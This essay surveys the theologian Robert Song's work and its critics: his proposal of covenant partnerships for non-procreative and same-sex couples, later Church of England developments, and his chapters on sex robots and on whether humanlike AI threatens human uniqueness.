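Song begins with the purpose of marriage in creation. In Genesis 1 God makes human beings male and female and then tells them to be fruitful and multiply. Song concludes that the goods of marriage are faithfulness, permanence and procreation, a list he adapts from Augustine. By procreation he means "an openness to having children as the result of the couple's sexual relationship" (quoted in This Side of Sunday, 2015). On this definition, a couple who hope for children but turn out to be infertile are fully married.

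Song next argues that, because of Christ, "sex BC is not the same as sex AD". In Luke 20 Jesus says that people who rise from the dead will not marry, because they can no longer die. Song reasons that where nobody dies, there is no need for births, and so no need for marriage. He also argues that Christ has changed how people come to belong to God. The promise to Abraham passed down through families, whereas people join the church by baptism, whoever their parents are.

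This makes sense of celibacy, which Jesus and the apostle Paul both practised. Celibate Christians show that a person can be complete without a spouse or children, as everyone will be in the resurrection, and Song wants Protestants to recover this calling. In his two-part blog review, Psephizo's *Covenant and Calling*, the New Testament scholar Ian Paul regards the argument up to this point as broadly traditional. A less friendly review, Anglican Ink's *Covenant and Calling by Robert Song*, objects even to this part of the argument. It argues that in Luke 20 Jesus is answering a riddle about a woman who had seven husbands, and that he says nothing about marriage mattering less in this life. It also argues that Christians still have a reason to bear children, which is to populate God's kingdom.

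Song argues that if Christ has fulfilled the purpose of procreation, one of the three goods is no longer necessary, though children are still a blessing. The other two, faithfulness and permanence, still have a purpose because they point forward to God's lasting commitment to human beings. So there may be room for a relationship that has these two goods and is fruitful in some way other than having children. Song calls this a covenant partnership. The partners would promise to be faithful until death and look beyond themselves, perhaps by fostering, adopting or doing other works of charity.

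Covenant partnership covers any couple whose relationship is not directed to having children, including a man and a woman who have decided against them. Song complains that churches describe such couples by what they lack. Fletcher, writing as a parish priest in *Jeremy Fletcher reviews ‘Covenant and Calling’*, considers it crucial that same-sex couples are not the starting point. But Song admits that a category that depends on intentions is awkward to apply. A couple might decide at thirty-five that they want a baby, and their relationship would then no longer fit the category.

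### Why the partners may be of the same sex, and why they may have sex

For same-sex couples to qualify, Song has to show that procreation is the only reason marriage needs a man and a woman. He considers three other reasons. The first is that male and female bodies fit together, but he replies that the shape of the organs makes no sense apart from reproduction. The second is that men and women may differ psychologically, but they do so only on average, and new research may change the findings. The third is theological, that man and woman together represent something about God, but Song thinks most people who argue this eventually rely on procreation.

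Preston Sprinkle, an American evangelical writer, praised the book in a Patheos post, "Toward a Theology of Same-Sex Relationships", and then disagreed with it in a second post. He accepts that no single psychological or physical difference between men and women is enough on its own, but thinks that many differences together might be. He also observes that the biblical passages most concerned with man and woman in marriage, such as Genesis 2 and Ephesians 5, never mention children. In Genesis 2, God makes Eve because it is not good for Adam to be alone.

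This is a good objection to the claim that procreation is the only reason, but it doesn't supply another reason, since a companion of the same sex can also relieve loneliness. In the comments under his review, Ian Paul grants that Song is right to ask what the difference between the sexes is for, if not procreation. He feels no need to answer, because Jesus and the apostle Paul treated the difference as essential to marriage whatever its purpose.

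Few traditional Christians would object to celibate partnerships, but Song also accepts sexual ones because he thinks the Bible gives sex purposes besides procreation, such as union in Genesis 2 and desire in the Song of Songs. He argues that Protestants who accept contraception, as most do, already accept that sex has a good of its own. He finds this good in desiring someone and being desired in return, which he calls a foretaste of communion with God.

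The argument from contraception will not persuade Catholics who reject contraception, and even for Protestants it proves less than Song needs. A couple may use contraception for years within a marriage that, taken as a whole, is open to children, so someone can approve of this and still think that sex belongs only in such marriages. Song also says that the New Testament looks forward to a life beyond both sex and marriage, so it seems odd for a sexual relationship to be a sign of that life. He would have to say that celibate people point to it by forgoing sex, which will end, and that partners point to it by enjoying something that resembles what will replace sex.

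### Jesus, the apostle Paul and the same hope

Song interprets the passages on same-sex acts in Leviticus and Romans 1 much as conservatives do, and he accepts that Paul repeats the prohibition in Leviticus. His case depends on distinguishing the surface of these texts from the "deeper structure" of the biblical story, in which belonging to Christ takes the place of family descent.

Ian Paul's main objection, in the second part of his review in Psephizo, is that Jesus and the apostle Paul shared the hope from which Song argues. Both saw that this hope made marriage optional and concluded that the alternative was celibacy. Ian Paul asks why the conclusion should change if the theology has not. Bunt, in *Covenant and Calling*, a review for the Christian organisation Living Out, adds that in 1 Corinthians 7 the apostle names two gifts, marriage and celibacy, with no space for a third.

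Song replies that the apostle may have read about committed same-sex couples but probably did not know any well, and that social and religious pressure would have made it almost impossible for him to approve of them. This may explain what the apostle wrote, but it does not show that he was wrong. His stated reasons came from Genesis and Leviticus, as Anglican Ink points out, and knowing admirable couples would not obviously have changed them. Song's reply also gives experience a larger role than the preface seemed to allow. He could say that experience only leads Christians to reread the Bible with better questions. On the Nomad Podcast he objected to a choice between "the plain truth of Scripture or disobedience", because he thinks Scripture works at several levels.

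His comparison to war is stronger. Jesus told his followers to turn the other cheek, yet most churches follow Augustine in allowing some wars as a way of loving neighbours who are under attack. Song asks why an appeal to love can justify killing in war but not same-sex relationships. He also asks what good it does to prohibit these relationships, since love is the point of God's law. Anglican Ink answers that societies flourish when married mothers and fathers bring up their own children. That is a reason to support such families, but it hardly explains what harm two women do by living together as a couple.

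Song wants churches to live with disagreement over same-sex relationships as they do with disagreement over pacifism. Anglican Ink argues that the cases differ because refusing to fight is not a sin, even if the pacifist is mistaken. But pacifists believe that soldiers in their own congregations have killed people wrongly, and they usually stay in the church. So Christians can share a church with people whose conduct they think gravely wrong, though this does not show that Song has read the Bible correctly.

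### Why not marriage?

Many supporters of same-sex marriage thought Song had offered too little. Readers who commented on Fletcher's review called the idea "separate and unequal" and asked what would become of same-sex couples with children. Several had not read the book, but they had found a weakness in its argument. Churches marry men and women in their seventies, who will have no children together, yet Song's proposal would place two women raising a family in the non-procreative category. Jeffrey John, an Anglican priest, has long argued that same-sex couples can be as faithful and fruitful as infertile married ones, an argument that makes it hard to justify giving their relationships a different name.

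Song discusses the name in his fifth chapter, where he considers three arrangements:

- Covenant partnerships could be civil partnerships. This would keep the distinction from marriage clear, but mostly same-sex couples would use them, and many people would see them as second best.
- The Church could simply call all such relationships marriage. Song thinks this would be easiest, but it might lose the connection between sex and children, and with it the particular gifts that gay couples and others could bring.
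- Covenant partnership could become the general category, with marriages open to children as one form of it. All couples would promise faithfulness, permanence and fruitfulness, and for some the fruit would be children of their own.

He sees many advantages in the third, which removes most of the inequality because every couple would make the same basic promises. Churches might still want to keep a separate service for traditional marriage, and a supporter of equal marriage could ask why it should have its own service.

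### The 2021 article and the 2023 chapter

Psephizo's *Where are the bishops leading on the sexuality debate?* reports that after the conversations the Pilling Group had proposed, the bishops recommended no change in the doctrine of marriage. The General Synod, the Church's governing assembly, declined to "take note" of their statement, and the archbishops called for a "radical new Christian inclusion". This led to *Living in Love and Faith*, which Psephizo's *(How) should we engage with Living in Love and Faith?* describes as a book of some 420 pages with a study booklet and videos.

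Song responded in 2021 with "Divorce or New Birth?", an article in the journal *Crucible* about this material and the Church's future. Durham University lists the article without a summary, but the title suggests he was again asking whether the Church could stay together.

As of late 2026, the Church of England still does not marry same-sex couples, but clergy may use the Prayers of Love and Faith for them in ordinary services. In October 2025 the bishops decided that separate services of blessing would need the Synod's formal approval, and that letting clergy marry a same-sex partner would need new legislation. Some headlines after a later Synod debate reported that the Church had abandoned blessing ceremonies, a claim Tall calls "quite wrong" in *Leaving in Love and Faith?*.

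Song's own position had moved by 2023. His chapter *Creator, Christ and Sexuality*, written for a handbook of Christian ethics, begins with the history of Christian teaching on sex. Augustine taught that married couples committed a pardonable sin if they had sex for any reason other than to have children. In the twentieth century Karl Barth and Pope John Paul II abandoned this view, and Barth also held that procreation had stopped being a duty once Christ was born. Song concludes that theologians who now defend same-sex relationships are continuing a long process of interpretation. A traditional reader can answer that Barth and John Paul II changed what married couples may do and why, but not who can marry.

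The chapter ends with seven brief propositions. In the fourth, Song says that marriage "no longer needs to be heterosexual" and makes it depend on whether the partners will commit themselves to faithfulness, permanence and fruitfulness. The term "covenant partnership" does not appear. His position is close to the third arrangement of 2014, except that marriage is now the general category, and it gives supporters of equal marriage most of what they wanted. It also answers two of the traditional objections. Sprinkle had asked where the Bible allows sex outside marriage, and Bunt had said that the apostle knew only two gifts. Song now recognises only two callings, marriage and celibacy, and places sex within marriage.

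But Jesus quoted "male and female" from Genesis when he taught about marriage, and a same-sex marriage conflicts with that more directly than a separate partnership did. Song also still assumes that procreation is the only reason there are two sexes. He infers this from Genesis 1, where the command to multiply comes straight after the creation of male and female, but this order would fit equally well if procreation were one reason among several.

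He still warns against losing sight of the body, and he insists that procreation is good. He reconciles these beliefs through the idea of the church as the body of Christ, which he had applied to genetics in 2007. In his view, some couples can bear witness that children are a blessing and others that nobody needs children to be complete, and no one person has to represent the whole truth. Song calls the propositions "lightly sketched". Before publishing them, he had also written about sexual desire where one partner is a machine, in a 2020 chapter on sex robots.

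## Robots and artificial intelligence

Song wrote about technology for more than twenty years before he wrote about robots. His Durham University profile lists posthumanism among his research interests, and two of his earlier chapters are about creatures that blur the boundaries between species. "Humanity, Divinity and Interspecies Embryos" (2009) is about embryos that mix human and animal material, and "Transgenic Animals and Ethics" (2013) is about animals to which scientists have added genes from another species. Intelligent robots would blur the boundary between people and the things they make. Song has published two chapters on them, in July 2020 and July 2021, both in collections edited by others.

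### Desire and touch

In *Love, Technology and Theology* (2022, first published 2020), the editor Scott Midson and other theologians consider whether technologies are "antithetical to love". Song's chapter, "Desiring Machines: The Sexbot Paradox" (2020), opens the part called "Love and Bodies", according to the contents list on the bookseller Books Express's page for the book.

The chapter has no published abstract. Its title can mean either that people desire machines or that the machines have desires. Song had argued in his book on same-sex relationships that part of the good of sex is desiring someone and being desired in return. A robot without feelings can only imitate desire, so its owner would not be desired in return. A robot that did have desires might not desire its owner, which would defeat the purpose of buying one. This may be the paradox in the subtitle, though the title alone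 is not enough to confirm it.

One of Song's doctoral students has since written at length about a related subject. *Losing Touch* (Graystone, 2025) starts from sex toys that two people in different places connect through the internet, so that each feels the other's movements. A user can also program the device to carry on while the partner is offline, and the sensation could be the same even though nobody is at the other end. Graystone concludes that a machine's touch is analogous to a person's but cannot fully replicate it without a loss of meaning. Graystone's case that this loss matters even if the user can't feel it depends on a belief, stated openly at the start, that the world has a meaning connected with God's intentions. Song supervised the thesis, but its conclusions are Graystone's own.

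### The Cambridge project

A reader's review on NetGalley says the second collection, Wyatt and Williams' *The Robot Will See You Now* (2021), came out of a three-year project at the Faraday Institute in Cambridge, which studies science and religion. John Wyatt, Beth Singler and Peter Robinson describe what is probably the same project in *Human identity in an age of machines*. It was one of six parts of a larger programme on human flourishing that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded. Wyatt is a doctor, Singler an anthropologist who studies new religious movements, and Robinson a computer scientist.

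The Faraday Institute's *Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines* expresses particular concern about humanoid robots that were becoming "virtually indistinguishable from human beings". This overstated how closely the robots of the time resembled people, but the team planned to investigate whether the difference was really narrowing. The research questions in Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Human identity in an age of machines* include what AI means for the belief that human beings are in the image of God, and whether machines that imitate people well make materialist views of the person more convincing. The team intended to pursue these questions through small discussion groups and interviews with specialists, including theologians.

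Song later wrote about both questions, but he was not a member of the team. He was also not among the nine speakers the Faraday Institute listed for a weekend course on the subject in September 2016. Three of those speakers (Wyatt, Robinson and Nigel Cameron) later wrote chapters for the book. Song may have joined a discussion group or given an interview, but he appears in the public record only as a contributor to the book.

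### A calling that people cannot lose

In *Robots, AI and human uniqueness*, Song (2021) begins by setting aside the practical worries that AI will take people's jobs, worsen prejudice and help large companies invade their privacy, along with the fear that hostile superintelligent robots could enslave or destroy humanity. He does so because what unnerves him is the idea of a machine as conscious, intelligent and emotionally responsive as a person, and what this would mean for human uniqueness.

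Song thinks the idea should disturb people without religious faith, but he expects it to unsettle Christians more. According to Genesis 1, God made human beings in his own image, and Christians have traditionally taken this to give humans a unique status above animals and the rest of creation. They also believe that God's Word became human flesh in Jesus. If nobody could tell a robot from a person, it would be hard to say what that unique status consisted of.

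Song thinks the engineering problems in building such robots are "formidable", but his argument does not depend on the robots being impossible or a long way off. He supposes that the engineers succeed, and argues that human beings would still have the calling God gave them in Genesis. He holds that Christ has fulfilled and renewed this calling, and that they can never lose it.

For many centuries theologians usually identified the image of God with a capacity, most often reason, and on that view a machine that reasons is a rival to human beings. If the image is instead a calling, it has to be given, as when God tells human beings in Genesis 1 to fill the earth and rule over its other creatures. A woman whose parents have asked her to look after the family farm keeps that responsibility even if a neighbour turns out to be a better farmer. This view also includes people whose place was doubtful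 when the image meant reason, such as babies and adults with profound cognitive impairment, provided the calling belongs to humanity as a whole and not only to those who can carry it out.

By late 2026 the best AI models could prove new mathematical results and write substantial software with little human help, but they were still less dependable than skilled people at much professional work. Song's argument would be no weaker if they caught up completely, because he grants that machines might match people in every capacity.

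Others who doubt that a machine could be a person have made a claim that is harder to prove than Song's. Singler (2016) recalls in *Reality, Robots, and Religion* that both computer scientists and theologians at the 2016 course called belief in the personhood of AI a "category mistake". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake with a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. To establish that belief in AI personhood is such a mistake, the speakers would have to show that no machine, however sophisticated, is the kind of thing that could be a person. Singler was unconvinced that the charge would make much difference in practice, since people only ever see the appearance of intelligence and feeling in one another. One speaker even imagined that some old friends might have been acting out the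 friendship all along. Song does not need to take a side in this dispute.

### Could God call a machine?

To establish that human beings are unique, Song needs to show that they keep their calling and also explain why nothing else could receive the same one. Genesis gives some reason for caution, because God tells the fish and the birds to be fruitful and multiply before he tells human beings to do so.

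Stephen Williams, who wrote the chapter before Song's, offers one such reason. According to NetGalley's reader, he holds that a vocation is inherently personal and that an AI cannot take it over. That may well exclude a chatbot with no inner life, but Song is discussing a machine with consciousness and humanlike emotional responses, and it is hard to see why God could not address such a machine. By granting it these qualities, Song protects his argument from technical progress but gives up the simplest reason for limiting the calling to humans.

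Jordan Wales focuses more on what a person is than on what a person must do. *The Icon and the Idol* (Wales 2023) draws on early and medieval Christian writers to consider sociable robots, and suggests that Western wariness of them may partly come from protecting an idea of the person as a "relational subject". Wales has also argued that a person must have consciousness and an inner life, and that AI of the present kind could never have them. In principle this separates a person from a convincing imitation, which Song does not try to do in his argument. But if someone built a machine with an inner life, Wales would have much more reason than Song to reconsider.

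Anne Foerst, whose chapter on loving robots comes just before Song's in the 2020 collection, treated the image of God in a 1998 article as a task that God assigns, not one based on anything special about human nature. She gave up the claim that it sets people apart from animals or machines, which left room for a sufficiently intelligent robot to take up the same task. Foerst and Song both start from something God asks of human beings, so the idea of a calling is not enough to show which of them is right.

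Song might do better to rely on the incarnation, which he mentions only briefly in his opening. Christians believe that God became a human being once, in a particular person, and no later invention can alter that. But many also believe that Christ came for the whole creation. The incarnation can therefore give human beings a distinctive place without proving that God would never call anyone or anything else.

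### How to treat a conscious machine

If a care home bought a robot that could feel pain and a resident hit it, Song's argument implies that human dignity would be safe, but it doesn't settle whether the resident would have wronged the robot. Song was answering a different question, though many people would want this one answered first.

On Song's argument, beings without humanity's calling can still matter, as nearly all Christians think dogs do. The subtitle of his chapter on transgenic animals, "Recognizing an Appropriate Dignity", suggests that he thinks even creatures made in a laboratory have a dignity suited to what they are. He could extend this idea to conscious machines, but that would be difficult because nobody knows even roughly what a good life is for a robot. People have some idea of what it is for a mouse because mice existed before laboratories did.

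According to a review by the William Temple Foundation, a theologian named Smith argues that certain machines might have "negative rights", which forbid particular kinds of treatment, because granting them may help people and the environment to flourish. For instance, a rule against beating humanlike robots might stop people from becoming crueller to one another. Such a rule would protect the care home's robot whether or not it feels anything, but if the robot does feel pain, the rule leaves out that pain, which is the most important reason not to hit it.

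The title of Michael Burdett's talk at the 2016 course, "Can We Say You to Artefacts?", alludes to the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished between meeting something as a You and using it as an It. Buber thought people treat one another in both ways at different times, and that someone can meet even a tree as a You by giving it full attention. On this view, people could treat a machine with respect without first deciding whether it is a person. But if a tree can qualify, so can almost anything, and the distinction gives little help when a machine's interests conflict with a person's.

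### Materialism and the "downgrading of human beings"

Song thinks people who fear robots should look instead at the beliefs behind the attempt to build them, above all naturalist materialism, the view that only physical nature exists and human beings are therefore wholly physical. If a mind is a physical mechanism for processing information, another mechanism could presumably do the same job, and humanlike AI begins to look achievable. In Song's view, people who reason this way lower the standing of human beings before anyone has built such a machine.

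According to a NetGalley reader's summary of the chapter, Song describes the disenchantment of the past few centuries, in which people stopped seeing nature as sacred or purposeful, and asks what then supports the high value they place on human life. If human beings are simply animals, they may point to their minds to justify this value, but AI could soon threaten that claim too. He therefore thinks people without religious faith should also be disconcerted. He concludes that Christians have less reason to worry about robots becoming more capable than about "the downgrading of human beings". In his first book, more than twenty years earlier, Song had discussed a similar question that George Grant put to John Rawls about equal justice.

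Neither materialism nor AI depends on the other, and Song is careful to write only that AI is "often thought to presuppose" materialism. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered the objection that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to human beings. He replied that this would limit God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. Many engineers also build robots without holding any particular view of the mind.

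Materialists do not have to think less of people, either. A surgeon who believes that pain is nothing more than the activity of nerves and brain cells has as much reason as anyone to use an anaesthetic. Equality is harder for materialists to explain. If people matter because they are intelligent, then cleverer people should matter more, and a machine cleverer than any person should matter most. Many materialists would answer that people matter because they can suffer or have a life that goes well, and that extra intelligence adds nothing. On that view, a brilliant machine that feels nothing would not matter more than a person. But the answer does less to explain why a patient who will never regain consciousness matters as much as anyone else. Song can still include that patient among those God has called.

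Whether AI leads people to think less of one another is an empirical question, and the evidence in the book seems thin. According to NetGalley's reader, Wyatt points out in his chapter how readily people now say that they are hardwired or lack bandwidth. But people have talked about letting off steam since the age of steam engines, probably without valuing one another any less. A better test would compare attitudes to others between people who spend a lot of time with humanlike machines and people who don't, ideally before and after the first group starts.

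A reader who doesn't believe in God cannot accept the calling, and Song's central argument includes no substitute for it. Such a reader can still accept his warning that basing human worth on superior intelligence puts that worth in doubt, because machines may surpass people. Most parents would not love a daughter less because a computer beat her at chess, and an atheist might say that her worth never depended on winning. But this doesn't explain what people owe to those whom nobody loves, and the belief that God has called every human being has an advantage on that question.

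### Song's position on AI risk

Song's subtitle, "learning what not to fear", refers to human identity, which he says Christians need not fear for because of AI. He explicitly leaves aside the dangers that particular uses of AI may pose to society, so his argument is compatible with thinking that AI is very dangerous. He appears to have published nothing on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Durham's list of his publications has no work on AI after the 2021 chapter.

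In *The Robot Will See You Now*, a review of the collection, Steven Croft (2021), then Bishop of Oxford and a member of the House of Lords committee on AI, would have preferred more attention to present dangers. He recommended reading the book backwards, because its last part deals with sex technology, jobs, healthcare and surveillance, while the earlier parts, including the theological one to which Song contributed, felt "a bit speculative and arm's-length". Croft had once lost sleep over the prospect of conscious machines, but by 2021 he was losing sleep over the unregulated AI that organisations were already using.

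This was a reasonable view of what was urgent, but Song's worry about downgrading people also applies to existing systems and does not depend on robots being conscious. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because a program gave her postcode a low score treats her as less than a person. Song's account of human dignity could help explain why someone at the bank should listen to her. Deciding which data the bank may use and how she can appeal would also require a good deal of law and statistics.
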